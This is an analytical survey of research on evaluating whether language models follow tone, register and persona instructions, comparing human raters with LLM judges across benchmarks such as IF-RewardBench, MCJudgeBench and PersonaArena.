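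People who had read a flattering description of the model started with a higher opinion of its usefulness and intelligence than people who had read an unflattering one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The researchers also examined what predicted changes in each person's opinion, using one scale for usefulness and ease of use and another for intelligence. An increase of one standard deviation in how far the model met expectations went with increases of 0.47 and 0.50 standard deviations on the two scales. The corresponding figures for the quality of the finished work were −0.01 and 0.11, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

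This result probably understates how much quality matters. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.30. Such a noisy measure would predict users' opinions poorly even if they noticed quality. Participants also reported both their expectations and their impressions themselves, which could strengthen the link between the two. The gap that the descriptions created is better evidence of that link, because the researchers assigned the descriptions. None of the questions concerned tone, but an officer who has heard that an assistant is exceptionally empathetic may well judge its letter against that description.

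Ms Brandt, the addressee, could say whether the letter felt warm to her. But she never saw the officer's instruction, and her disappointment about the grant may affect how she reads every sentence. If she found the letter cold, that wouldn't prove the model had ignored the instruction. Her answer is better evidence of whether the letter worked than of whether the model complied.

Most benchmarks use third-party raters, who have no stake in the text but have to imagine someone else's taste. The students in Itzhak and colleagues' study found this hard, especially when they didn't share or understand the user's technical preferences.

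Third parties can also miss things that specialists see. Chi and colleagues asked lay raters whether responses agreed with the upset person's version of events. By majority vote, they caught only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Training matters there because kind wording can obscure the fact that a response agrees with the person. It is less obvious that anyone has comparable expertise in judging whether a rejection letter is warm.

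A sensible way to measure adherence is to have the officer explain what she meant and who Ms Brandt is, then give that explanation to raters who don't know which model wrote each letter. This removes some ambiguity without making the score depend on the officer's opinion of the model.

### Noise or information?

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that each text has a true score and that raters miss it by random amounts. They therefore use the average as the gold label, or the majority verdict for yes/no questions, and address low agreement by adding raters or training them better. Lai and colleagues, for example, adjust for each rater's use of the scale and average the two scores.

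If the errors really are random, averaging works well. When two raters' scores have a correlation of $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of $k$ similar raters:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

With $r$ at 0.52, the result is 0.68 for groups of two raters and 0.87 for groups of six. Style scores averaged over six raters would therefore be about as consistent as single raters' content scores were.

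Averaging can also help when comparing models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between human and LLM judges' ratings of individual responses ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each model improved agreement substantially, although it was still lowest for deference.

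Pei and Jurgens take the opposite view. They argue that using agreement to measure quality assumes a single right answer, and that on subjective tasks many disagreements between raters reflect valid differences in views. If so, averaging the ratings would discard those differences. Suppose half the raters take "warm" to mean cheerful and give the gushing letter a 5, while the other half take it to mean kind and give it a 1, so that it averages 3. If everyone gives the draft with "I'm sorry" a 3, both letters get the same gold label. Recruiting a hundred more raters would make that label more precise, but it still wouldn't show that raters disagreed about the gushing letter.

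On this view, the gold label should record the distribution of ratings, or there should be separate labels for different groups or meanings. An LLM judge would then have to predict both the average score and which texts people disagree about. Current evidence is discouraging. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compared people's ratings of the formality and carefulness of unusual spellings with ratings from LLMs. The LLMs' ratings varied less, and the amount of variation for each item didn't match the human pattern well. The comparison is uneven, since the human variation came from different people and the LLM variation came from asking the same model repeatedly.

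Preserving disagreement between raters also requires many ratings per item. Pei and Jurgens collected an average of 6.7 ratings per email, which is high for the field but far too few to give each email a separate label for every age group.

They also found that an existing gold label may reflect one group's views. Scores from an earlier dataset of offensive comments correlated at 0.66 with the averages of White raters but only about 0.4 with those of Black or Asian raters. Some of this difference is probably statistical, because White raters supply most of the ratings in a sample that matches the US population, which makes their averages less noisy.

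Neither position covers every case, and researchers mix them. Pei and Jurgens themselves removed one of the eight raters in their pilot on offensive comments, because software that estimates raters' competence gave that person a very low score. Researchers can also separate noise from information by having the same people rate the same letters again a few weeks later. If a rater changes their verdict on the gushing letter, the original disagreement was at least partly noise. If the cheerful camp and the kind camp both give the same scores again, the instruction was ambiguous, and only the officer can say which camp is right.

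### How high is the human ceiling?

The choice of gold label also affects what counts as a good automatic scorer. If the raters' errors are random, the highest correlation a scorer can reach with the average of $k$ raters is $\sqrt{r_k}$, which it would reach by giving the true scores. For the style ratings, this limit is about 0.72 with a single rater and 0.83 with the average of two, both higher than the 0.52 between two raters. One of the classifiers that Lai and colleagues tested reached 0.67, which is above 0.52 but doesn't mean that it judged formality better than a person.

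A fair comparison tests human raters and LLM judges against the same label. For example, an evaluator can set aside one rater's scores, then compare both those scores and the LLM judge's with the average of the other raters' scores. If the judge matches that average as closely as the rater does, it could reasonably stand in for one more rater from the same group.

Matching the level of agreement among human raters may not be much of an achievement when that agreement is low. In Morabito and colleagues' study, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the human raters' was 0.301, and the correlation among the human raters was 0.298. GPT-5 was as good as another human by this measure, but a single score from either would be a poor basis for deciding which of two messages was better. The same researchers used a smaller model to classify users' messages as collaborative or directive. The human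 annotators had a kappa of 0.51 with each other, and the model had a kappa of 0.27 with them, so the model had clear room to improve.

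## How reliable are LLM judges of tone and register?

Across all kinds of instructions, the best LLM judges recognize met requirements almost as well as people do but miss more unmet ones. They fall furthest behind people on requirements about style and role. They can still do well on tone when the difference between responses is plain, though deciding whether a single letter is warm enough is harder. In the vibe-testing study, students and LLM judges agreed 88% of the time about which response to an original prompt had the better tone.

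### Ranking responses and catching failures

Wen and colleagues built IF-RewardBench to test judges rather than the models that write the responses. It has 842 instructions, each with about five requirements, and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Code labeled some requirements as met or unmet. For the rest, two college students labeled each response independently, and an inspector re-examined every disagreement. The researchers tested 22 judges: 14 general language models and 8 reward models, which are trained specifically to score responses.

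The general models judged responses in two tasks. In the first, the judge marked each requirement on a checklist as met or unmet, and the response's score was the share marked as met. In the second, the judge compared the responses two at a time without a checklist, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking. The last two columns of the table give the Kendall correlation between the judge's ranking and the benchmark's.

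| Judge | F1, met requirements | F1, unmet requirements | Ranking with checklist | Ranking without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |

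Gemini-3-Pro was the best judge, with a score of 0.609. Ignoring ties, this means it ordered about 80 of every 100 pairs correctly. Humans scored 0.755, or about 88 pairs. The human score comes from new annotators and inspectors who repeated the labeling procedure. Because an inspector settles disagreements in that procedure, one student working alone would probably have scored lower.

The judges differ mostly in how well they detect unmet requirements. The responses met 74.6% of the requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as met would get an F1 of about 0.85 for met requirements, as high as Llama-3.3-70B's, but an F1 of 0 for unmet ones.

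LLMs show the same weakness when they check grammar benchmarks. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), 5.5% of the sentence pairs in one benchmark were the kind the check was supposed to find. LLMs that chose between the two sentences found only 9% to 20% of those pairs, while a single human judge found 47%. LLMs that rated each sentence separately found 38% to 52%, but raised more false alarms.

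Wen and colleagues also compared the judges by type of requirement. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well two sets of yes/no labels match and doesn't reward a judge for always giving the more common answer. Judges generally did better on numbers and format than on "Style" and "Situation", and the gap between judges and humans was widest on those two. The "Style" result doesn't isolate tone, because the category also covers genre and narrative perspective.

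The researchers suggest that yes/no labels may be too coarse for requirements that depend on social context. That can't fully explain the gap, because people did better with the same labels. The students may also have shared a rough sense of how much warmth is enough for a "yes", while the judges used a different threshold. Some of the gap would then come from convention rather than an inability to recognize tone.

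The rankings also leave out many of the finer distinctions that matter for tone. The researchers kept a pair of responses only if the better one met every requirement the other met, plus at least one more. Annotators then removed pairs in which both responses broke the same requirement but one broke it less badly. Such a benchmark could test whether a judge ranks the warm letter to Ms Brandt above the formal one, but it would leave out the comparison between the formal letter and the draft with "I'm sorry" if the annotators considered neither warm.

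Judges also had more trouble ranking responses from stronger models, probably because those responses were better and differed less. As models improve, evaluators will need judges that can distinguish between increasingly similar responses.

A judge that ranks responses poorly may still be tolerable for choosing a draft, but much less so for measuring how well models follow instructions. In a separate test, judges picked the best of eight responses. Gemini-3-Flash, using a checklist, picked responses that met 85.1% of the requirements, and Qwen-2.5-7B picked responses that met 80.7%, even though their ranking correlations were 0.572 and 0.094 respectively.

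### When a checklist helps

Every general model that did both tasks ranked responses better with a checklist. The reward models had no checklist, and none scored above 0.133. Besides the checklist, the tasks differ in that a judge scores responses one at a time in the first and compares pairs in the second. Wen and colleagues think the main problem is that judges struggle to identify the requirements in a complex instruction.

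The results for simple and complex requests support that explanation. When the whole instruction was in a single message, GPT-5-mini ranked responses almost equally well with a checklist (0.523) and without one (0.521), and Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better without one (0.589, against 0.561 with it). Both did worse without a checklist when requirements came from earlier messages or a system prompt. If the officer pastes in her draft and adds "be warm", a strong judge may gain little from a checklist.

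Judges ranked responses least accurately on a set of instructions in which the system prompt and the user often contradicted each other. The benchmark gives priority to the system prompt, but judges tended to prefer responses that obeyed the user. Without a checklist, 14 of 16 judges had a negative Kendall correlation on this set, meaning they ordered more pairs incorrectly than correctly. GLM-4.6 had the lowest correlation, at −0.568. Only GPT-5-mini (0.211) and Gemini-3-Flash (0.161) were above zero.

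The two published examples concern bullet points, quotation marks and similar details of format. The same error could occur with tone, for instance if the foundation's system prompt required formal letters and the officer asked for a chatty one. Such an error is little evidence of whether a judge recognizes formality. GLM-4.6's explanation for one verdict was that the user's latest, more specific instruction usually takes priority, so it was applying a different rule about whose instruction counts. A checklist sets that rule before judging begins.

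### Partial compliance

IF-RewardBench has only two labels, so it can't show how judges rate a slightly warm letter. MCJudgeBench, by Lee and colleagues, adds the label "partial". Its responses come from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, because stronger models would have produced too few failures. The researchers tested seven judges, four of them both with and without reasoning (working through the problem before answering), for 11 runs in all.

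Most judges gave too much credit for partial compliance, answering "yes" more often than "partial" when the human label was "partial". If raters gave the draft with "I'm sorry" partial credit for warmth, such a judge would probably answer "yes", and an evaluation that relied on it would overstate adherence.

Accuracy is misleading here because 555 of the 653 labels (85.0%) are "yes". A judge that always answered "yes" would be more accurate than 8 of the 11 runs, including both runs of GPT-5.2 and both of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its macro-F1 would be only about 0.31, or (0.92 + 0 + 0) / 3, because it would never find a "partial" or a "no". All 11 runs scored higher on this measure, from 0.441 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.637 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning.

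The choice of measure also changes which judge looks better. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning (85.3% against 82.8%), but its macro-F1 was only 0.529. Claude is the better choice for finding the letters that aren't warm. Lee and colleagues note that Qwen3.5-4B may have benefited from being in the same family as the model that wrote the responses.

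Only 51 of the 653 requirements concern style. The paper does not report accuracy for style alone, and 51 cases would be too few to estimate it precisely. If style requirements fail as often as the others, only about 8 of the 51 have a label other than "yes", so the difference between a judge that caught six of them and one that caught four could easily be luck. The claim that judges over-credit partial warmth in particular is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, since warmth has no obvious point at which "partial" becomes "yes".

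*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) measures whether models give up a position under pressure. Its LLM judge and human annotators disagreed mostly about partial capitulation. Even on the simpler question of whether the model gave in at all, two humans had a kappa of only 0.395 with each other, and the judge had kappas of 0.405 to 0.469 with them. This suggests the judge is about as good as a second annotator, but the comparison covers only 30 responses, too few to conclude that it is better. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for judge errors in MCJudgeBench, where the human annotators agreed closely.

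### Judges that lean one way

A judge may also be much better at recognizing one style than its opposite. Overall agreement hides this when one style is more common. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) controlled the formality of text from four diffusion language models. For two of them, only 22–27% of the baseline text was informal. A judge that called every text "formal" would label roughly three-quarters of that output correctly but miss every informal text.

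A judge that leans toward labeling texts formal can make two models look very different even when they follow register instructions equally often. Suppose the judge's labels match raters' labels on 95% of the texts raters call formal but only 50% of those they call informal. A user asks one model to sound formal and another to sound informal, and each complies in 80% of its responses. The judge would label 86% of the first model's responses formal (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50) but only 41% of the second's informal (0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05).

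These rates are invented, but an LLM judge could plausibly be biased towards "formal". A casual letter from a competent model usually has correct spelling and complete sentences, which could lead the judge to label it formal.

### Why reported correlations differ so much

Reported correlations between human and LLM ratings range from 0.14 to more than 0.8. The lowest is from *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, for ratings of how deferential single responses were. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on material unrelated to tone, and 36 of them reached at least 0.80. This range may partly reflect differences in the judges' skill, but also the choice of texts, whether scores were averaged, and the trait being rated.

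**The spread of the texts.** It is easier to agree about which letter is warmer when one is affectionate and the other is hostile. If a human and a judge make independent errors of the same typical size, the expected correlation between their scores is

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the texts' true scores and $e$ is the standard deviation of each assessor's errors. The correlation rises when the texts differ more, even if both assessors are exactly as error-prone as before.

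Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, show how far apart researchers can push the texts. They steered models towards or away from a personality trait by adding a vector to the models' internal activations, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the resulting text from 0 to 100. Some of the average scores were:

| Trait | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards | Steered strongly towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
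| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

If each average were the true score of one text, and a human and a judge both made errors of about 10 points, their scores would have an expected correlation of 0.90 for "outgoing" and 0.27 for "self-interested". Real responses vary around these averages, so the exact correlations mean little, but the same two assessors would look excellent on one trait and poor on the other.

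Ordinary requests for warmth probably produce texts that differ little in warmth. The models' text already scored 90.8 for compassion without steering, and steering added only about six points. With the same 10-point errors, the expected correlation over the last three "compassionate" scores is about 0.07. Strongly steered texts can show whether a judge recognizes compassion at all, but not whether it can choose between two kind letters to Ms Brandt.

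In a study of 25 models, a panel of three LLM judges and 151 people rated responses for five traits. Averaging the ratings for each model raised the correlation between the judges' and people's ratings from 0.14 to 0.25 for deference, but only from 0.60 to 0.63 for guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse).

Averaging each model's scores over the same set of prompts cancels random errors, but it also removes the differences between prompts. Many models sound more guarded when they answer a risky request than when they give restaurant tips, and such differences help people and judges agree about single responses. Their removal is probably why guardedness gained so little from averaging. The researcher had also selected the responses for the human raters to cover low, middle and high scores from the judges, and this extra spread probably raised the correlations for single responses.

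An average for each model can show that one model tends to be more deferential than another. But the officer wants to know whether a particular letter is warm, so the relevant correlation is the one for single responses.

**The concreteness of the trait.** The next table compares the five traits. The first column of figures gives the intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently people rated the same response. The last column gives the human ceiling for the correlations in the column before it.

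| Trait | People, single responses | People and judges, model averages | Limit from human noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Human raters agreed most about guardedness and verbosity, where they can point to a refusal or an unnecessary disclaimer. The LLM judges also agreed with one another most about these two traits, and least about deference. To judge whether a model deferred to the user, a rater has to decide what the model should have said instead.

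Concreteness doesn't explain everything. People agreed least about responsiveness, yet their average ratings of it correlated well with the judges'. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on only 25 models. The 95% confidence interval for deference runs from −0.21 to 0.59, and the one for responsiveness from 0.06 to 0.86. If the estimate of 0.25 for deference is roughly right, noisy human ratings aren't the only problem, since it is well below the limit of 0.56.

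A judge can also do well on a concrete trait such as verbosity by relying on a simpler cue such as length. The LLM judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. People apparently gave less weight to length and more to whether the extra words were useful. A judge rating warmth could make the same kind of mistake by counting apologies.

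An LLM judge's scores can correlate highly with those of human raters without the two giving the same verdicts. In *Judge's Verdict*, only 27 of the 36 judges that passed the correlation test reached the top tier on Cohen's kappa.

### Consistent judges can be wrong

A judge is consistent if it gives the same letter the same verdict every time, and correct if that verdict matches the gold label. A judge that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent but wrong whenever the gold label is "no". Lee and colleagues measured both. To measure consistency, they ran each judge five times with a setting that lets its answers vary, and counted the requirements whose verdict changed at least once.

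| Judge | Reasoning | Labels that changed | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 2.9% | 82.2% | 0.585 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | on | 14.1% | 84.8% | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 5.2% | 82.8% | 0.637 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 6.6% | 85.8% | 0.598 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 14.7% | 80.9% | 0.616 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 24.2% | 85.3% | 0.529 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most consistent judge, but it misjudged 18% of the requirements. Reasoning made it more accurate but also nearly five times as likely to change a label. Qwen3.5-4B changed almost a quarter of its labels and still had one of the highest accuracies. The researchers measured accuracy with random variation turned off, so an evaluator who leaves it on could see somewhat different results from the less consistent judges.

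Reordering the requirements in the judge's prompt, reformatting them, or moving sections of the prompt also changed between 3% and 11% of the labels, depending on the judge. Lightly rewording or reordering the response changed between 4% and 8%, even though human annotators had confirmed that the correct labels stayed the same. Most of these edits corrected mistakes about as often as they introduced them. Some requirements seem to have been borderline for the judges, so small edits could change the labels in either direction.

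Repeated runs can reveal this kind of inconsistency. If the draft with "I'm sorry" passes three times and fails twice, the officer knows that the verdict is uncertain. But a judge that mistakes gushing for warmth could pass the gushing letter all five times, and that agreement would make the wrong verdict look more reliable.

Majority voting has the same limitation. When Wen and colleagues took the majority verdict from five runs of GLM-4.6, its ranking correlation rose from 0.422 to 0.484, but nine runs did no better than five. Qwen-3-32B's correlation rose only from 0.285 to 0.296. Voting removes errors that vary between runs, so Qwen probably made most of its errors in every run.

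A panel of different LLMs may also share errors. In the study of 25 models, the models also filled in questionnaires about their own behavior. Their self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. LLMs may therefore share an idea of responsiveness that people don't, in which case agreement within a panel would be poor evidence that people would agree with it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference between the two correlations was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and the researcher did not correct for testing several traits.

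## How is a persona instruction judged?

"Write as a skeptical editor" calls for a voice, a stance, some knowledge and a way of behaving, or conduct. An assessor needs different material to check each part:

| Part | What the skeptical editor does | What an assessor has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | sounds brisk and hard to please | the response |
| Stance | doubts something in the draft | the response and the draft |
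| Knowledge | spots what is vague, missing or wrong | the draft and the facts behind it |
| Conduct | comments on the letter without rewriting it, and stays critical of later drafts | the whole conversation |

Voice is the easiest part to fake. Suppose the foundation's officer asks for a skeptical editor and gets this announcing note:

> I've been an editor for thirty years, and I'm skeptical of everything I read. I seriously doubt this letter is ready to go out. Every claim has to be justified, so I suggest going through it closely and checking whether you believe each sentence.

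The note that announces skepticism would suit any draft, because it expresses no specific doubt. The editor's note in the first section never mentions skepticism, but it identifies a claim that the draft doesn't support, that the budget was "unclear". A judge that looks mainly for signs of skepticism could still prefer the note that announces it, because that note has more of them.

A specific doubt can also be wrong, as in this mistaken note:

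> Twelve out of 140 is one in twenty. No panel is that strict. Check the figures before this goes out.

The objection has the right voice and stance, but 12 out of 140 is about one in twelve, and a judge has to do the calculation to notice the mistake. Other objections depend on facts outside the draft. In the note, the editor warns that Ms Brandt can't fix "unclear" by March, which is a fair point if she receives only the letter. If the foundation encloses the panel's comments with every letter, she already knows what to fix and the objection fails. A judge that sees only the draft can tell that the objection is plausible but can't check whether it is sound.

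Whether the mistaken note fails the instruction is debatable. Real editors make mistakes too, but the officer presumably asked for a skeptical editor to find real problems. An evaluator can avoid settling this by asking separately whether the response raises a specific doubt and whether that doubt holds up. The mistaken note raises a specific doubt that doesn't hold up, and the announcing note doesn't raise one.

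### How role-play benchmarks score personas

Early studies of role-play relied on human experts. Because that was slow and expensive, some researchers turned to measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of a response with that of a reference text. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a role can have many correct responses. One editor might question the word "unclear" and another might question the March deadline, so a good note may share few words with the reference.

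Later benchmarks didn't need a reference. CharacterEval (2024), which has Chinese dialogues for 77 literary characters, uses a model trained to score responses. PersonaGym, from the same year, has models answer questions in their assigned roles. In *PersonaArena* (2026), Shi, Lian and colleagues object that question-and-answer tests are too unlike ordinary conversation, where a persona comes out gradually. A model could tell an interviewer that it never trusts a figure, then accept every figure in the officer's draft.

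Shi and colleagues also avoid famous characters, because a model may have memorized how they talk. Their benchmark has 1,000 personas based on blog posts, with private details replaced. For each test, an LLM sets up a scene to suit the persona. The model under test plays the main character, and another model plays the two or three other characters. The scene can end once the main character has revealed enough about their background, personality, values, interests and experiences.

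Three LLM judges then score the transcript on eight qualities, including knowledge, behavior and emotional expression. The benchmark averages their scores unless the scores differ substantially. In that case, a fourth LLM decides based on the reasons and supporting excerpts from the disagreeing judges.

The panel's scores had an overall correlation of 0.683 with human ratings. Qwen3-32B, the best of the three judges, reached 0.669 on its own. In Shi and colleagues' figures, Qwen3-32B agreed better with people than the panel did on four of the eight qualities: behavioral accuracy, immersion, behavioral coherence and interaction richness. Their paper nevertheless says that the panel did better on all eight. For behavioral coherence, which is close to conduct in the table above, the panel's correlation was 0.419 and Qwen3-32B's was 0.542.

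An improvement of 0.014 hardly justifies running three judges and an arbiter, but the panel does protect an evaluator who has no human ratings to show which judge is good. An evaluator who chose DeepSeek-R1 as the only judge would have had a correlation of 0.330.

### Can the judge tell who is speaking?

Zhou and colleagues test whether a model can identify who is speaking, a more basic ability that they consider necessary for judging role-play. They give the model a line from a named character, a reply from an unnamed one, and profiles of four candidates. The model then estimates how likely each candidate is to be the speaker of the reply. Most of the dialogues come from 771 English novels. Smaller sets come from Chinese screenplays and from videos in which experts explain a subject to people at five levels of knowledge.

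The researchers made the task hard on purpose. For the novels and screenplays, they chose wrong candidates whose profiles resembled the right one. They also removed very short replies, as well as dialogues where the model Qwen-max gave the right answer a probability above 50%. This reduced more than 110,000 dialogues to 28,565.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, identifying the speaker in 68.8% of dialogues. DeepSeek-R1 reached 64.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.0% and GPT-4o 40.9%. Random guessing among four candidates would get 25%. Twenty volunteers, all undergraduates or PhD students, averaged 90.8% on a small sample.

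One published error shows how voice can mislead a model. Hermione Granger complains that nobody can Apparate (teleport) inside Hogwarts, and the reply quotes something "Mr. Weasley" said. Ron Weasley would have called his father "Dad", so the speaker is Harry Potter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave Ron an 85% probability of being the speaker, partly because the casual tone suited him. A judge that relies on tone in this way could also be misled by the announcing note.

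The gap between models and people is less certain than the two headline figures suggest, because the volunteers answered only 50 questions. Zhou and colleagues took these from the dialogues that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. They argue that people would do even better on the full benchmark, but that doesn't follow, because the sample may leave out many dialogues that people would find ambiguous too. A confident mistake suggests that the model missed a clue or followed a false one, whereas a dialogue with no decisive clue would probably have made it less confident.

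It also contains 45 dialogues from novels and only three from screenplays. The volunteers got 93% of their answers right on the novels and 60% on the screenplays, although three dialogues are too few to say much about screenplays in general.

Some of the questions are also faulty. One lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate candidates. Another marks Tywin Lannister as the correct answer, although the researchers' explanation supports his son Tyrion. People probably did better than these models, but it is unclear by how much. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current judges.

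Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge that can't identify the speaker can't credibly assess how well someone plays a role, because it may attribute one character's words to another. This is a serious problem when a scene has several unlabeled speakers. However, the officer's request already specifies the role, a skeptical editor, so the judge only has to decide whether the response fits it. A line can fit both Ron and Harry, so a judge that identified Ron as the speaker might still be right that the line suits Harry.

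A judge that fails the test may still be usable, but if it considers Harry's own words much more typical of Ron, it may well mark Harry down for them. The best response to a poor score is to compare the judge with human raters on the persona in question. That comparison is still needed after a good score, because a judge that recognizes a character's voice may not be able to spot an unsound objection.

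The most useful result for choosing a judge is that QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, scored 54.0%, while Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size but lacks that training, scored 37.7%. Taking a majority vote over several answers from one model made almost no difference.

### Agreement about personas

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* directly compares an LLM judge with people. The researchers started with real conversations in which a user had given a model both a role and a task. They wrote each request in two versions that differed only in the role, such as "as a data scientist", and left out tasks that depended on the role. Both versions had the same one to three constraints that code could check. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns. The researchers tested eight models, with about 1,340 pairs of conversations each.

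For each quality, an LLM wrote three to seven yes/no questions. Content questions came from the version without a role and applied to both responses. Style questions came from the version with the role and, in the main results, applied only to responses written with a persona. Qwen3.5-397B was the main judge, and the share of questions passed became a score from 1 to 5.

Three annotators then scored 100 pairs without knowing which response had the persona. The next table shows the range of agreement between the judge and the three annotators. Kappa measures agreement on the individual questions. The last column gives Spearman's correlation, which compares how two assessors rank the responses.

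| Quality | Kappa | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Persona embodiment | 0.77–0.83 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Expert depth | 0.76–0.78 | 0.84–0.89 |
| Complete, usable output | 0.73–0.78 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Correctness | 0.69–0.80 | 0.78–0.84 |
| Consistency on the task | 0.43–0.57 | 0.60–0.63 |
| No unsupported specifics | 0.49–0.63 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Consistency of style | 0.06–0.51 | 0.36–0.69 |
| Register and genre | 0.36–0.54 | 0.37–0.48 |

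Persona embodiment means the response reflects the role's perspective, experience and values. It had the highest agreement, while the other two style qualities had the lowest. The researchers suggest that the assigned persona gives assessors something explicit to compare the response with. Register has no such reference point, and the annotators also agreed poorly with one another about it.

This explanation is plausible, and the way the researchers built the questions probably helped. The questions couldn't name the role, so the LLM had to turn it into qualities that an assessor could observe. For the skeptical editor, one question might be "Does the response identify a claim that the draft doesn't support?" People and judges can answer that fairly consistently. But their agreement doesn't show that the LLM chose the right questions. If every question had been about dry humor, assessors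 could have agreed perfectly without checking whether the editor found any problems in the draft.

Most register scores were also high and close together, which tends to lower kappa and correlation. Seven of the eight models scored between 87 and 93 out of 100 for register, while scores for persona embodiment ranged from 47 to 80.

The annotators also received both responses in each pair, but it is unclear from the description of the procedure whether they applied the persona questions to both. If they did, the responses without a persona would have failed many of the questions, and these easy cases would have raised agreement. The high agreement figures are therefore good evidence that the judge can detect whether a response has a persona, but weaker evidence that it can compare two attempts at the same persona.

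Every model scored higher for register than for persona embodiment. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 91 and 68. This suggests that models imitate an editor's tone more easily than an editor's thinking, although the low agreement about register makes the comparison uncertain.

Judges that agree on individual questions can still reach different conclusions about correctness. Four LLMs rescored the same 200 pairs. Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the responses with a persona slightly higher on correctness, by 0.08 and 0.02 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored them lower, by 0.07 and 0.15 points. Correctness is the quality closest to whether the editor's objection is sound, so an evaluator who relied on one judge could easily draw the wrong conclusion about it.

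### What a persona costs

The same pairs show how well models did the rest of the task when they took on a persona. For five of the models, the table gives the share of prompts on which the model met every checkable constraint, and the change in expert depth on the five-point scale.

| Model | Constraints met, no persona | Constraints met, persona | Change in expert depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +0.96 |
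| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +0.05 |

All eight models followed the constraints 17 to 30 percentage points less often when given a persona. This is the study's most reliable finding, because code checked the constraints and no judge could have favored one version. Compliance fell most for constraints on the body of the text, such as required keywords, forbidden words and length, and fell less for required titles and section labels.

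In one example, a user asked for a regular expression (a search pattern for text) and banned commas from the response. Without a persona, the model returned only the expression. With an "analyst" persona, it added an explanation containing four commas and told the user that the expression itself had none. Explaining one's work suits an analyst, but the commas broke the user's rule.

With a persona, the odds of meeting a constraint were about an eighth of the odds without one. Adjusting for response length barely changed that figure, so longer responses don't account for the decline.

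Length did matter for unsupported specifics, such as invented statistics, citations or institutions. The main judge's scores for avoiding them fell slightly in six models and rose slightly in two. In the Qwen models, which had the largest increases in length, the decline disappeared after an adjustment for length. The decline is still a drawback of the persona, because the persona led the models to write more, and a user who asks for a medical researcher may get an invented reference in the longer answer.

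The researchers didn't look up any of the claims, so the scores measure how often a response made a specific claim without support, and some of those claims may have been true. In the editor example, a note saying that "most funders give three reasons for a rejection" would sound more expert than the plain draft but could be made up.

In return, most models showed more expert depth and wrote more complete documents or plans. The Qwen models' gains were smaller but did not disappear when the researchers compared responses of similar length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception. It gained no depth, and its output was slightly less complete. A persona score alone would hide these differences, because a model can play an analyst convincingly while ignoring the user's ban on commas.

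### Personas that fade

A persona can also be present in the first response and fade later, which researchers call drift. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured drift in conversations of more than 100 rounds, where a round is one user message and one response. They tested seven models with eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They described the character in a system message and instructed the model to stay in the role.

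Half of the conversations were interviews, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In the other half, the user made ordinary requests taken from real conversations, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers also ran both kinds without a persona as a baseline.

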